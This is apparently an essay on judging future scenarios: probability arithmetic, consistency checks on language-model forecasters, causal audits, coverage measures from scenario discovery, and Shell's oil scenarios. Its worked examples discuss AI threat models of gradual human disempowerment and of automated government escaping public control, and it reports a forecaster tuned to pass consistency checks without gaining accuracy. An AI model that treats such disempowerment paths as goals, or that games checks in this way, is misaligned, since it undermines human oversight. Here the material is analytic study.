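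Participants who saw both options may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem in another experiment by showing each participant only one version, and they found the same effect. The participants, mostly professional analysts, were attending a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities on average. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which probably made the story easier to believe.

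This is a serious problem for scenario writers, because their work is largely to supply such reasons. Asking readers to judge whether a scenario is plausible rather than probable may not help much. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports experimental support for the view that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it. If so, readers who overestimate the probability of a detailed story may also overestimate its plausibility.

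Critics can misuse the arithmetic too. An author can describe the automation of office work in one step or in five. If the single step has a probability of 0.8, the five smaller steps need to average about 0.96 each, because $0.96^5$ is roughly 0.8. A critic who gives each of the five steps 0.8 gets 0.33, and the event then looks unlikely only because it was divided into more steps.

Supporters of a scenario can also reply that its end state does not depend on one particular route. If three independent routes lead to the same end, and each has a probability of 0.11, the probability that at least one succeeds is

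$$1-(1-0.11)^3\approx0.29$$

This is a good reply to someone who dismisses the end state because one account of it is unlikely. But the routes have to be independent, and routes to the same end often share steps. If all three share five of their ten steps, the probability of the end state drops to about 0.23. If they share nine, it drops to about 0.13, barely above the 0.11 for a single route. The extra routes also don't make the original scenario any more likely. Someone who defends an end state this way should describe the other routes, so that critics can check how much they overlap.

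### Can consistency predict accuracy?

Language models are convenient for testing whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and 1,000 more that a language model had generated from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024. The researchers combined the questions into logically related sets and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the questions one at a time.

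They used ten checks. The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and of its not happening to add up to 1. The conditional check requires that

$$F(P)\times F(Q\mid P)=F(P\text{ and }Q)$$

where $F$ is the probability that the model gives, and $Q\mid P$ means $Q$ on the assumption that $P$ happens. A further check extends this to three events, which is the same calculation as for a scenario with three steps.

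They measured the size of a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, whoever won.

The table shows how closely some of these violations correlated with the models' Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means that models with larger violations were also less accurate.

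| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A different measure of violation, based on statistical noise, gave higher combined figures of 0.85 and 0.66. So consistency predicted accuracy, but how well depended heavily on the kind of consistency. The conditional checks worked well on both sets of questions, while the negation check was useless or worse on the news questions.

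Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. To see how much general ability might explain, they compared the Brier scores with error rates on a college-level knowledge test and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency checks correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, though with so few models the difference may not mean much. The models all date from 2024, and the researchers warn that later ones may not follow the same trend. They also cite a study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered reworded questions and whether the answers were true.

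A second experiment raises more concern about using consistency as a target. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a small OpenAI model several related questions and then adjusted its answers to agree. This improved consistency on the checks they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several checks by answering 50% to every question. It would fail the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5, and this may be one reason that check was more informative.

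Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Researchers can already use these to score models for consistency. But until the questions resolve, the evidence that consistency predicts accuracy comes from questions that took months to resolve, and many scenarios are set decades ahead.

### From probabilities to narratives

There is a more basic reason to doubt that these results carry over to scenarios. The models answered each question separately and couldn't adjust one answer to fit another, so when a model's answers were consistent, this was some evidence that it had a coherent picture of the subject. A scenario's author sees the whole text and removes contradictions while revising it. The finished text may be consistent because the author understands the subject, or because someone edited it carefully. Such editing is much like what the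 forecaster did when it adjusted its answers to agree, which made them more consistent but no more accurate.

The checks also depend on rules that nobody disputes, such as the rule that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. There is no such rule for how strongly collapsing wages promote transfers, and most narratives contain no probabilities to check.

One could ask a scenario's author for probabilities. Suppose the author gives a 70% chance that AI replaces most office workers by 2040. A week later, the author gives a 60% chance that governments would lose most of their income-tax revenue if that happened, and in a third session, a 55% chance that both will happen. The first two figures imply a 42% chance of both, so at least one of the three has to change. The author can work out which one without waiting until 2040. This would test the author's judgement more than the text,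 but it would apply the conditional check, which did best with the language models, to the links between a scenario's steps.

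## Can a reader trace what causes what?

An author can give consistent probabilities for every step of a scenario without explaining why one step would lead to the next. Causal transparency is how well a reader can identify each causal step, the grounds for it and the assumptions behind it. Consistency only requires that the parts can be true together. "Wages collapse, and a year later the government cancels an election" is consistent, but a reader can't tell whether the first event causes the second, or how.

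*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) condenses the gradual loss of human control into a hazard, an event and a consequence: AI systems acquire general capabilities, they displace human labour, and humans lose autonomy. The sequence is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people who lose their jobs would also lose their autonomy. The accompanying explanation is that people without economically viable jobs couldn't afford to meet their basic needs. With the reason stated, readers can dispute it. They might reply that government transfers would keep these people fed, or that well-fed people can lose their autonomy too.

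A scenario can use causal language without making clear what causes what. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "single causal chain" that starts when governments attend to conspicuous problems and neglect more consequential ones. One of its links is that institutions become less able to exercise judgement each time they bypass humans. This could mean that experienced officials leave, that nobody trains new ones, or that ministers stop consulting those who remain. Each would require different evidence and a different remedy.

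### Where outsiders lost track

Kosow uses the term "traceability" for a broader version of this quality, and treats it as a substitute for taking part in building the scenarios. People outside the team that built a set of scenarios can make an informed choice about using them only if they can follow what the team did. Kosow lists four things they need to follow: which future developments the team considered, how it thought those developments influence each other, how it combined them into each scenario, and why it chose this set of scenarios. Causal transparency mostly concerns the second, how the developments influence each other.

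Kosow applied her criteria for traceability and consistency to two projects that combined the cross-impact balance method with computer simulation. One project, a demonstration for Germany's federal environment agency, prepared input data for a group of environmental models of Germany in 2030. The other used a simulator of Lima's water system to produce scenarios of the city's water management in 2040. She drew on project documents, participant observation and 32 interviews, and rated traceability on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

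| What people tried to trace | Outsiders or non-experts | Experts in the method |
|---|---|---|
| Which developments the team considered | 5 | 5 |
| How the developments influence each other | 2 | 6 |
| How the team composed each scenario | 3 | 6 |
| Why it chose this set | No separate rating | 3 in Germany, 1 in Lima |

Outsiders could see what the scenarios assumed would happen but had trouble seeing why. Cross-impact analysts write down a justification for each influence they score, but these justifications were no longer visible once the teams turned their results into storylines and input figures for the simulations. Some insiders had the same difficulty. The modellers had not done all of the cross-impact work themselves, and members of the groups that helped build the scenarios gained only a rough understanding of the method.

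The simulation models also contained causal assumptions. In the German project, nobody systematically compared these assumptions with those in the cross-impact model. In Lima, the comparison was tacit and selective, and Kosow rated the agreement between the two models at 2 out of 6. A storyline and its figures could therefore seem to match even if the causes behind them differed.

The German scenarios scored 6 out of 6 for internal consistency but only 2 for how well outsiders could trace the influences in them. So a scenario can be consistent without being transparent to outsiders, who most need the explanation. However, the ratings are one researcher's assessments of two projects, and Kosow found that neither traceability nor consistency mattered much to most of the people she interviewed.

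### A causal audit

Kosow had access to the teams and their documents. Readers who have only the finished text can still audit its causal steps:

1. List the events in the order the author gives.
2. For each pair of neighbouring events, name the mechanism, meaning what the first event changes and who then acts differently.
3. Mark the mechanism as observed if someone has documented it in a comparable case, inferred if other evidence points to it, and assumed if neither applies.
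4. State what would block it.
5. Record who would have reason to respond but does nothing in the scenario.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on human officials, who can use discretion and question or refuse orders. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on automated government, adds that software between citizens and ministers can keep bad news from the ministers. Together these arguments suggest an example of a chain of events, in which agencies automate most administrative work, fewer officials judge individual cases, ministers receive fewer warnings about harmful policies, and the public has less control over the state.

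| Link | Mechanism | Status | What would block it | Who does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation leaves fewer officials judging cases | Agencies cut the jobs that software can do | Inferred | A law that an official must approve every decision against a citizen | Unions, legislators |
| Fewer officials means fewer warnings | No official sees the harm and objects, and citizens must prove the software wrong | Observed in one case | An independent appeals body | Claimants, courts, journalists |
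| Fewer warnings means less public control | Ministers continue harmful policies, and voters learn of the harm too late | Assumed | Published error rates, frequent elections | Opposition parties, voters |

The first link rests on incentives. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because software is faster and eventually cheaper than officials, because rival states will automate too, and because AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't challenge authority out of conviction. These are good reasons to expect automation but weaker reasons to expect fewer officials judging cases, since an agency could move its staff from routine claims to appeals.

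A real case supports the second link. *The Chancellor Trap* describes an automated system in Australia that raised debts against welfare recipients. It presumed the debts were correct, so recipients had to prove otherwise, and in practice they could hardly challenge them. According to the paper, this insulated the cabinet from the effects of its policy for long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy. That comparison is only an inference, because nobody ran the same policy by hand. The case also shows how the link can break, because someone did eventually respond, and it ended in a Royal Commission.

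The third link is the weakest, and the analogy with rentier states doesn't support it. Kulveit and colleagues point to these states, which get their money from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less. The analogy is about where a government gets its money, and a government could automate every office and still depend on income tax from people with jobs. It supports a separate chain, in which AI replaces workers throughout the economy and taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages.

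Authors are badly placed to do the last step of the audit, because they have already decided how everyone behaves. In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe a group procedure in which someone from outside the team plays each stakeholder and explains how that stakeholder would react to an event in the story. The team adds the reactions, shows everyone the new version and asks again, until the participants are exhausted. In the example, a person playing a claimants' lawyer would probably say that the lawyer would sue the agency soon after the second event. The author would then have to explain why the lawsuit fails or comes too late. Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer by suggesting that people who review AI decisions may need AI to do it, but this adds another link to audit.

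Wright and colleagues also recommend reasoning backwards from an extreme outcome to its possible causes. They warn that reasoning forwards is easier but tends to follow familiar causal models. A reader who asks what could weaken public control might think of emergency powers in a war, which the chain leaves out.

### More than a trigger

Two people can agree that one event causes another and mean different things by it. Cairns and Wright (2018) report in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development* that scenario workshops in the Intuitive Logics school leave "cause" undefined, so participants draw arrows between driving forces loosely. In an example from Wright and colleagues, one group of forces includes stable interest rates and the availability of funding for housing. An arrow from stable rates to funding might mean that stable rates prompt banks to lend, or only that they allow banks to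 lend if something else prompts them.

Derbyshire and Wright (2017) argue in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* that the standard method focuses too much on "efficient" causes, the agents or events that start a change. They propose a step-by-step method that draws on Aristotle's wider analysis of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* describes the search for causes as a search for answers to the question "why?" and names four kinds of cause. In the usual example of a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze, the formal cause is the shape, the efficient cause is the sculptor's work, and the final cause is the statue's purpose.

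The same four questions can improve the first link of the example. The efficient cause is a minister's order to automate. The material cause includes the digital records that the software needs, so the order would achieve little in a country that keeps its files on paper. The formal cause is how the law and the agency are organised, such as a rule that lets software issue binding decisions. The final cause is what the minister wants. An appeals body with many staff would defeat the aim of saving money, but a minister who wants obedient administrators might oppose that body even if it cost nothing.

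An account that gives only the order as a cause can't explain why the same order would have different effects in two countries. The wider analysis helps find what could block a link, but it also gives authors more causes to mention without showing which matter most. Final causes, or purposes, need particular care because an economy or a culture doesn't have purposes as a minister does. Speaking figuratively as if it did can hide a missing mechanism.

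Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, advise scenario teams to look beneath events for trends, then for the structures behind the trends, and finally for the beliefs that sustain those structures. They particularly recommend studying past surprises to find out what people expected, why they were wrong, and what else might have happened. In the example, a team would study earlier reforms of public administration whose effects on public control surprised the people who introduced them.

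### Clear mechanisms can be false

A scenario can make clear what causes what and still be wrong. Many nineteenth-century physicians believed that foul air from rotting matter caused cholera. Their theory named a source, a route and an effect, so anyone could follow it, but people mainly catch cholera from contaminated water and food.

Marking a mechanism as "observed" reduces this risk only a little, because an author can pick the one case that fits. Bradfield and colleagues discuss the same problem in historical writing, where writers build a narrative around a few events selected from a vast number. An auditor should also look for cases where the cause was present and the effect did not follow, such as an agency that automated its work and still received complaints.

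A real process can also be hard to describe clearly. People took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event, which makes it hard to write as a list of cause-and-effect pairs. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may overlook how much a state's need for human workers keeps it responsive to its citizens, because they have never seen a state without that need. A reader who favors clear causal chains could take a military coup more seriously than a slow decline just because the coup is easier to describe.

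This is a reason for an audit to accept loops and multiple causes, but not vagueness. Authors who say that everything influences everything else can still pick out one loop and explain it. Another response is to rely less on causal explanation, as in a method Derbyshire and Wright published in 2014, which complements scenario planning "by omitting causation".

Building a numerical model requires the modeller to specify every relationship. Kosow cites one researcher's hope that this will make the accompanying stories clearer, but she considers it just as plausible that a project combining models and stories inherits the difficulties of both. She also cites a finding that even publicly accessible models contain hundreds of implicit assumptions. As with the ten-step scenario, the result of multiplying probabilities depends heavily on the figures chosen. Using 0.7 for each of the three links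 in the example gives a 34.3% chance that the whole chain holds. The decimal place comes from the multiplication and reflects no new knowledge about public administration. Figures from 0.5 to 0.9 would give anything from 12.5% to 72.9%.

Defenders of causal transparency can accept all of this and still argue that a transparent scenario is easier to criticise, even if it is no more likely to be true. In the example, a critic can see that the third link has no evidence behind it, and that a record of ministers dropping automated policies after public complaints would count against that link. Publishing a model helps in the same way. It let critics examine the calculations behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress.

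But this benefit depends on somebody criticizing the scenario and on readers weighing the criticism fairly. A transparent scenario will usually attract more specific objections than a vague one, so readers who only count objections will prefer the vague scenario.

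## Do the scenarios cover what could happen?

Coverage is how much of the relevant range of possible futures a set of scenarios represents. A scenario can be consistent and easy to trace and still leave people unprepared because something else happens. That isn't necessarily a fault in the scenario, since an author who explains how a dry decade would empty a city's reservoirs doesn't also have to describe a flood. But if a city plans with four scenarios and all of them are about drought, the set has poor coverage. Judging coverage is harder than finding mistakes in a text because the reader has to think of futures that the scenarios leave out.

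### Four stories that share an assumption

Planners in many fields build their sets of scenarios with a two-by-two matrix. Workshop participants list the forces that could affect the question, group them into clusters and imagine two extreme outcomes for each cluster. They then pick the two clusters that seem most uncertain and important. These become the axes, and each of the four combinations of outcomes becomes a story.

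Suppose participants in a workshop want to know how AI will affect people's influence over their government. They build four scenarios from two axes, the ownership of AI systems (a few companies or many) and regulation (strict or loose). In one scenario, a handful of companies write their own rules, and in another, hundreds of small firms answer to a powerful regulator. But AI keeps improving in all four, because nobody made its progress an axis. The participants may never have discussed whether AI would keep improving.

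Planners who start by reducing many uncertain factors to a few drivers lose interesting and plausible combinations of those factors, according to *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016). An easy way to look for such gaps is to list everything that is true in every scenario. Here the list would include continued progress in AI, and probably also peace between the major powers. Some shared assumptions are harmless, but if a plan would fail without one of them, the planners need a scenario in which that assumption is false.

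### Coverage and density

Some analysts use scenario discovery to avoid choosing axes in advance. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe it as a quantitative method that defines scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Analysts run a computer model many times with different values for the uncertain factors and mark the runs that interest them, usually the failures. An algorithm then searches for conditions that these runs share. Each scenario is the set of all simulated futures that meet the same conditions, and someone can write a story about it afterwards.

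Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen explain two measures of how good such a region is, which they credit to a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{futures of interest inside the region}}{\text{all futures of interest}}$$

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{futures of interest inside the region}}{\text{all futures inside the region}}$$

Suppose a model produces 1,000 futures, and in 100 of them people end up with little influence over their government. One scenario consists of the futures in which agencies automate most of their work and courts rarely hear appeals. There are 80 such futures, and 60 of them are among the 100. The scenario's coverage is 60/100, or 60%, and its density is 60/80, or 75%.

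The scenario misses 40 futures in which people lose influence, so its coverage is incomplete. Its density is below 100% because people keep their influence in 20 of the 80 futures where agencies automate and courts rarely hear appeals. The conditions still matter a great deal, because people lose influence in 75% of the futures that meet them, compared with 10% of all the simulated futures.

Improving one measure usually worsens the other. A region that contains all 1,000 futures has 100% coverage but only 10% density, so it doesn't show which conditions lead to bad futures. A region that contains a single bad future has 100% density but 1% coverage. The most common algorithm starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side. In its simplest form, it chooses the cut that leaves the box with the highest density. The analyst then picks one of the resulting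 boxes, considering coverage, density and the number of factors that define the box, since people find scenarios with many conditions hard to understand.

Bryant and Lempert applied the method to a policy of getting 25% of American electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine uncertain factors, such as the production cost of biofuel, to find out when the policy would become unacceptably expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial that imitates their analysis, has 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first box that the algorithm finds is defined by conditions on six factors and contains 45 runs. All 45 are of interest, so the box's density is 100%, but its coverage is only 51%. A story based on this box alone would be very reliable but would describe only about half the cases of interest.

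It therefore makes most sense to measure coverage for a whole set of scenarios. In the example of lost influence, the first scenario covers 60 of 100 bad futures. If a second scenario covers 25 of the remaining 40, together they cover 85%. If the second instead covers only 50 futures that the first already covers, the pair still covers 60%, however different the two stories sound.

These figures are less objective than they look, because both measures depend on which futures the model can generate. Suppose another modeller adds foreign interference in elections, which the first model left out, and produces 1,000 further futures. People lose influence in 100 of these, none of them inside the first scenario's region. The scenario's coverage falls from 60% to 30%, although the scenario itself hasn't changed. Analysts also choose the runs to explore the possible combinations thoroughly, so the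 shares aren't probabilities, and 100 bad futures in 1,000 doesn't mean a 10% chance of a bad future.

Nobody can calculate these figures for most written scenarios, because they have no simulation behind them. A critic can still ask the same questions in words. How many other ways could people lose influence? How might they keep it even if everything the scenario assumes were true?

### Choosing scenarios that differ

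Without a model, planners can at least check that their scenarios differ from each other. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, identify two common faults in scenario sets. One is conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual. The other is a lack of balance, where planners arbitrarily mix a few cautious scenarios with a few extreme ones. They found that a set of storylines from climate research was less diverse than it could have been.

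A simple measure of diversity is the number of factors on which two scenarios differ. In the workshop's matrix, neighbouring scenarios differ on only one, either ownership or regulation. Adding progress in AI as a third axis would give eight combinations, more than most users want to read. But the workshop could vary all three factors in only four stories.

| Scenario | Progress in AI | Ownership | Regulation |
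|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continues | A few companies | Strict |
| B | Continues | Many companies | Loose |
| C | Stalls | A few companies | Loose |
| D | Stalls | Many companies | Strict |

Any two of these scenarios differ on exactly two factors, and each state appears twice. The workshop has removed its hidden assumption about progress without lengthening its report. But no two scenarios differ only in regulation, so readers can't compare two of them to see what regulation does by itself. The workshop would also have to check that each combination is consistent, since a set could easily become more diverse by including a future that contradicts itself.

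Scenarios can also differ in ways that don't matter. Two accounts of a city's water supply might have different mayors, languages and building styles but the same rainfall. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by combining two ways of picking a few scenarios from the many that a simulation can generate. Either could produce a poor set if used alone. A search for vulnerability finds futures in which a policy fails, and a search for diversity keeps planners from choosing five versions of the same failure.

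More scenarios don't always help. Carlsen and Talebian measured the diversity of six major sets of global scenarios and found that the sets did relatively well. But they also suggest that a larger set may represent more of the possible futures and contain more repetition. Their measure has the same limitation as coverage, since analysts can compare scenarios only on factors that someone has listed.

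### Where should the range end?

A planner could make any set of scenarios more diverse by adding an asteroid impact. Most planners exclude such scenarios by asking whether they are plausible, so the range of futures they consider depends heavily on how people judge plausibility.

Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, argue that people judge a scenario's plausibility by how well it fits what they already know. It fits well if several separate things they know support it, and if it needs no convoluted explanation and little conjecture about things not mentioned. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" fits easily. If the balloon melted instead, the reader has to assume the pin was very hot. A complicated scenario still seems plausible if people know enough that supports it, but conjecture makes even a simple, well-supported scenario seem less plausible.

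Connell and Keane built a computer model of this process, and its ratings closely matched people's. In earlier experiments, they had found that people rate a pair of events as more plausible if the first seems to cause the second than if one merely follows the other. However, much of this research used pairs of sentences about simple events. Readers have much more to consider in a scenario that covers thirty years of politics, and they may judge it differently.

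If the account applies to long scenarios, plausibility is a poor way to limit the range of scenarios. An unprecedented future has little support in what people already know and requires much conjecture, so they will find it implausible even if it is going to happen. The limit will also vary with each judge's existing beliefs. Connell and Keane describe how people judge plausibility, but don't claim that these judgements predict the future.

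The philosopher Gregor Betz draws a distinction that depends less on what seems familiar, between possibilities that have been shown to be consistent with what is known and those that merely haven't been refuted. If old tree rings record a twelve-year drought near the city, and the climate hasn't become wetter since, a hydrologist can show that another is possible. Perhaps nobody has found evidence of a forty-year drought, but nobody has shown that the climate rules one out either.

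A city that plans only for droughts that have been shown to be possible assumes that its hydrologists have already discovered the worst that could happen. But if it plans for every scenario nobody has refuted, it will never finish, and vague scenarios will be easy to include because they are hard to refute. It seems better to consider both kinds of scenario, label them clearly, and spend money on an unrefuted one only if the damage would be severe or the precaution is cheap. A scenario counts as shown to be possible only if all its parts can happen together, and its label can change as research continues.

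### Asking people for surprises

Even a careful label doesn't help with a future nobody has imagined. Risk analysts sometimes add an "other" category for everything they haven't thought of. Derbyshire and his colleagues object that this doesn't prevent anyone from being surprised. They wanted to know whether people would consider more extreme futures if planners asked for "surprising" outcomes instead of "plausible" ones.

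The participants were 264 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree or equivalent qualification. After brief training, each participant studied diagrams of the forces behind monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price. The diagrams gave the figures for August 2021, 2,989 deaths and £264,244. Participants then estimated a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022.

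The experiment had a three-by-two design, with three wordings of the request (for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values) and two types of diagram (simple or complex). Each participant saw a simple diagram for one quantity and a complex diagram for the other. The main measure was the range, the gap between a participant's high and low estimates.

| Wording | Deaths, simple | Deaths, complex | House price, simple | House price, complex |
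|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

For house prices, the averages in the table suggest that "surprising" roughly doubled the range compared with "plausible", a clear effect. Derbyshire and his colleagues also report significantly wider ranges for deaths with "surprising" than with either of the other words, but this result is weaker. With the complex diagram, "surprising" and "plausible" gave almost the same range. With the simple diagram, the standard deviation was about 124,000, three times the average, so a few enormous answers probably account for much of the difference.

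"Plausible" gave a significantly wider range than "probable" for house prices but not for deaths. The published p-values match one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. This is defensible, since the researchers had predicted the direction. With two-tailed tests, the difference between "plausible" and "probable" for house prices would not be significant at the usual 5% level, and neither would the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths.

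A questionnaire at the end supported this finding. Participants rated how well 11 statements, such as "likely to happen", described the word in their instructions. They consistently distinguished surprising outcomes from the rest, but some distinguished plausible outcomes from probable ones less clearly. This is awkward for planners who ask for "plausible" futures expecting the word to make people consider more than what is likely.

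In this experiment, the complexity of the diagrams had no significant effect on the range of outcomes participants imagined, although they did notice which diagrams were more complex. Derbyshire and his colleagues had expected a longer chain of causes to make people less certain. They suggest that complexity may have had opposite effects that cancelled out, or no effect at all.

Participants didn't have to be experts on epidemics or housing, and they worked alone online for about 20 minutes. A real scenario workshop can last several days, and experts may argue each other into or out of an extreme estimate. The experiment also measured how wide the ranges were, but a wider range isn't necessarily better, because someone can write down a huge number without knowing what could lead to it. A planner who asks for surprises should therefore also ask what would cause them, and check those causes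 as carefully as those in any other scenario.

### What recent AI scenarios leave out

People who write AI scenarios disagree so strongly that their scenarios might seem to cover most of what could happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, traces much of the disagreement to three questions: whether present methods, given more data and computing power, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), how quickly AGI would change the economy, and how fast it would improve once it reached human level. The report defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the report, and its human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

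The report treats AI 2027 as the most detailed public account of the view that present methods are nearly enough. It associates *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with scepticism about rapid economic change. The first two rows of the table follow the report's descriptions of these positions, and the other two refer back to accounts of lost human influence earlier in this discussion.

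| Work | Progress in AI | Spread through society | What drives events |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Very fast | Probably fast | AI systems automate AI research |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | Possibly fast | Slow, over decades | Regulation, reorganisation and infrastructure limit adoption |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Continues | Step by step, eventually deep | Competition pushes companies and states to replace people |
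| *Policy myopia* (2026) | Has reached AGI | Institutions increasingly bypass humans | Governments neglect less conspicuous problems |

The first two scenarios differ less on technology than they seem to, because someone can expect AGI within a few years and still expect offices, hospitals and factories to take decades to reorganise around it. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing in which productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But they point out that software spreads much faster than electric motors, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They don't think current adoption and productivity figures can settle how fast the transformation will be, because slow gains now are consistent with either a slow transformation or the early years of a fast one.

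All four works assume that AI keeps improving or has already become very capable. The workshop's matrix concealed this assumption, but Sarma and colleagues make it openly in their own analysis. They say that progress could stall because of a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation, but they don't develop that future in detail. They do describe researchers who think present methods will hit fundamental limits, and who might expect AGI only in the 2050s or later. But that is a view about timing, and nobody can plan for it as they could for a described sequence of events.

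At least three possible futures are not the main path of any scenario. In the first, AI progress stalls but existing systems keep spreading. Agencies automate decisions with mediocre software because it is cheap, and people lose influence without anyone building AGI. The Australian debt system caused harm without anything that advanced. In the second, people lose influence and later recover it. For example, after a scandal, a legislature bans automated decisions on benefits and rehires officials. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they describe effectively irreversible, so their account excludes this future by definition. In the third, some countries hand much of their administration to AI while others keep human officials and suffer no great disadvantage. This would contradict the claim that competition forces everyone to automate.

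None of the four works was meant to be a complete set of scenarios, so it would be unfair to blame any of them for these gaps. The gaps matter to a government that reads the four together and assumes that such different authors must have thought of everything. If it could commission one more scenario, one in which progress stalls but automation continues would probably add more coverage than another about rapid progress. That scenario would be useful even if the government thought a stall unlikely, as long as a stall would make its plans fail.

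## Does a scenario correct its readers' assumptions or mislead them?

A government could commission every scenario its planners had left out, and its ministers could read them all without changing their assumptions. Many planners would call that a failure, which is why Wilson's list of criteria includes "challenge". But a scenario can also change what people believe without making their beliefs more accurate.

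### Pierre Wack at Shell

The best-known argument that scenarios should challenge their readers' assumptions comes from Pierre Wack, who ran the business environment division of Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he argued that scenarios help managers deal with uncertainty only if they rest on a sound analysis of reality and change managers' mental models, meaning their working assumptions about how the world behaves.

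According to Wack, Shell's early scenarios failed the second condition. Each of the four was internally consistent, and together they covered a wide range of futures, but top management couldn't use them. His team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted, and concluded that no major exporter had both ample reserves and the ability to spend the income that rapid pumping would bring. Exporters would therefore limit production, and prices would rise steeply.

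In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios in two families. In the first, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975. The second assumed there would be enough oil, and was designed to show how much would have to go right for that to happen. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles": explorers had to make huge discoveries in every oil province, exporters had to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or other event could create a need for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30% chance of sufficient discoveries in each province, so success in all of them was very unlikely. This was a good use of the conjunction rule, because it weakened a belief that managers had found comfortable.

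The managers enjoyed the presentations, but within months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He decided that his task was to change how managers saw their situation, not just to produce a good document. The 1973 scenarios treated the disruption as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how others would respond. The oil embargo began that October.

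This is a participant's history, published twelve years after the crisis that made the scenarios famous. Wack gives no measurements of what managers believed before and after reading the scenarios. He also writes that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, so the embargo may have changed minds that the scenarios had not. Managers remembering 1973 could also easily overstate how likely they had thought the events were. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting, reports that many experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to events that happened than they had.

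Later writers have added little evidence. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, notes a lack of empirical research on Wack's contribution, although Wack's articles are among the most cited in the field. A retelling in Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's planners had foreseen the crises "to some extent", but that their method was never really about prediction. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, consider Shell's later scenarios perhaps less farsighted than the early ones but more influential, because senior leaders took more ownership of them.

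Even if Wack's account is accurate, he wanted managers to replace one belief, that oil demand would keep expanding smoothly, with another, not to become less certain in general. The 1973 set did include two alternatives in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, but Wack called them "phantom" scenarios and considered them illusions. He sensibly used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. He was broadly right about oil, but a planner who was wrong could have used the same techniques just as persuasively, which is why Wack's first condition, a sound analysis, matters so much.

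### Wider ranges and higher confidence

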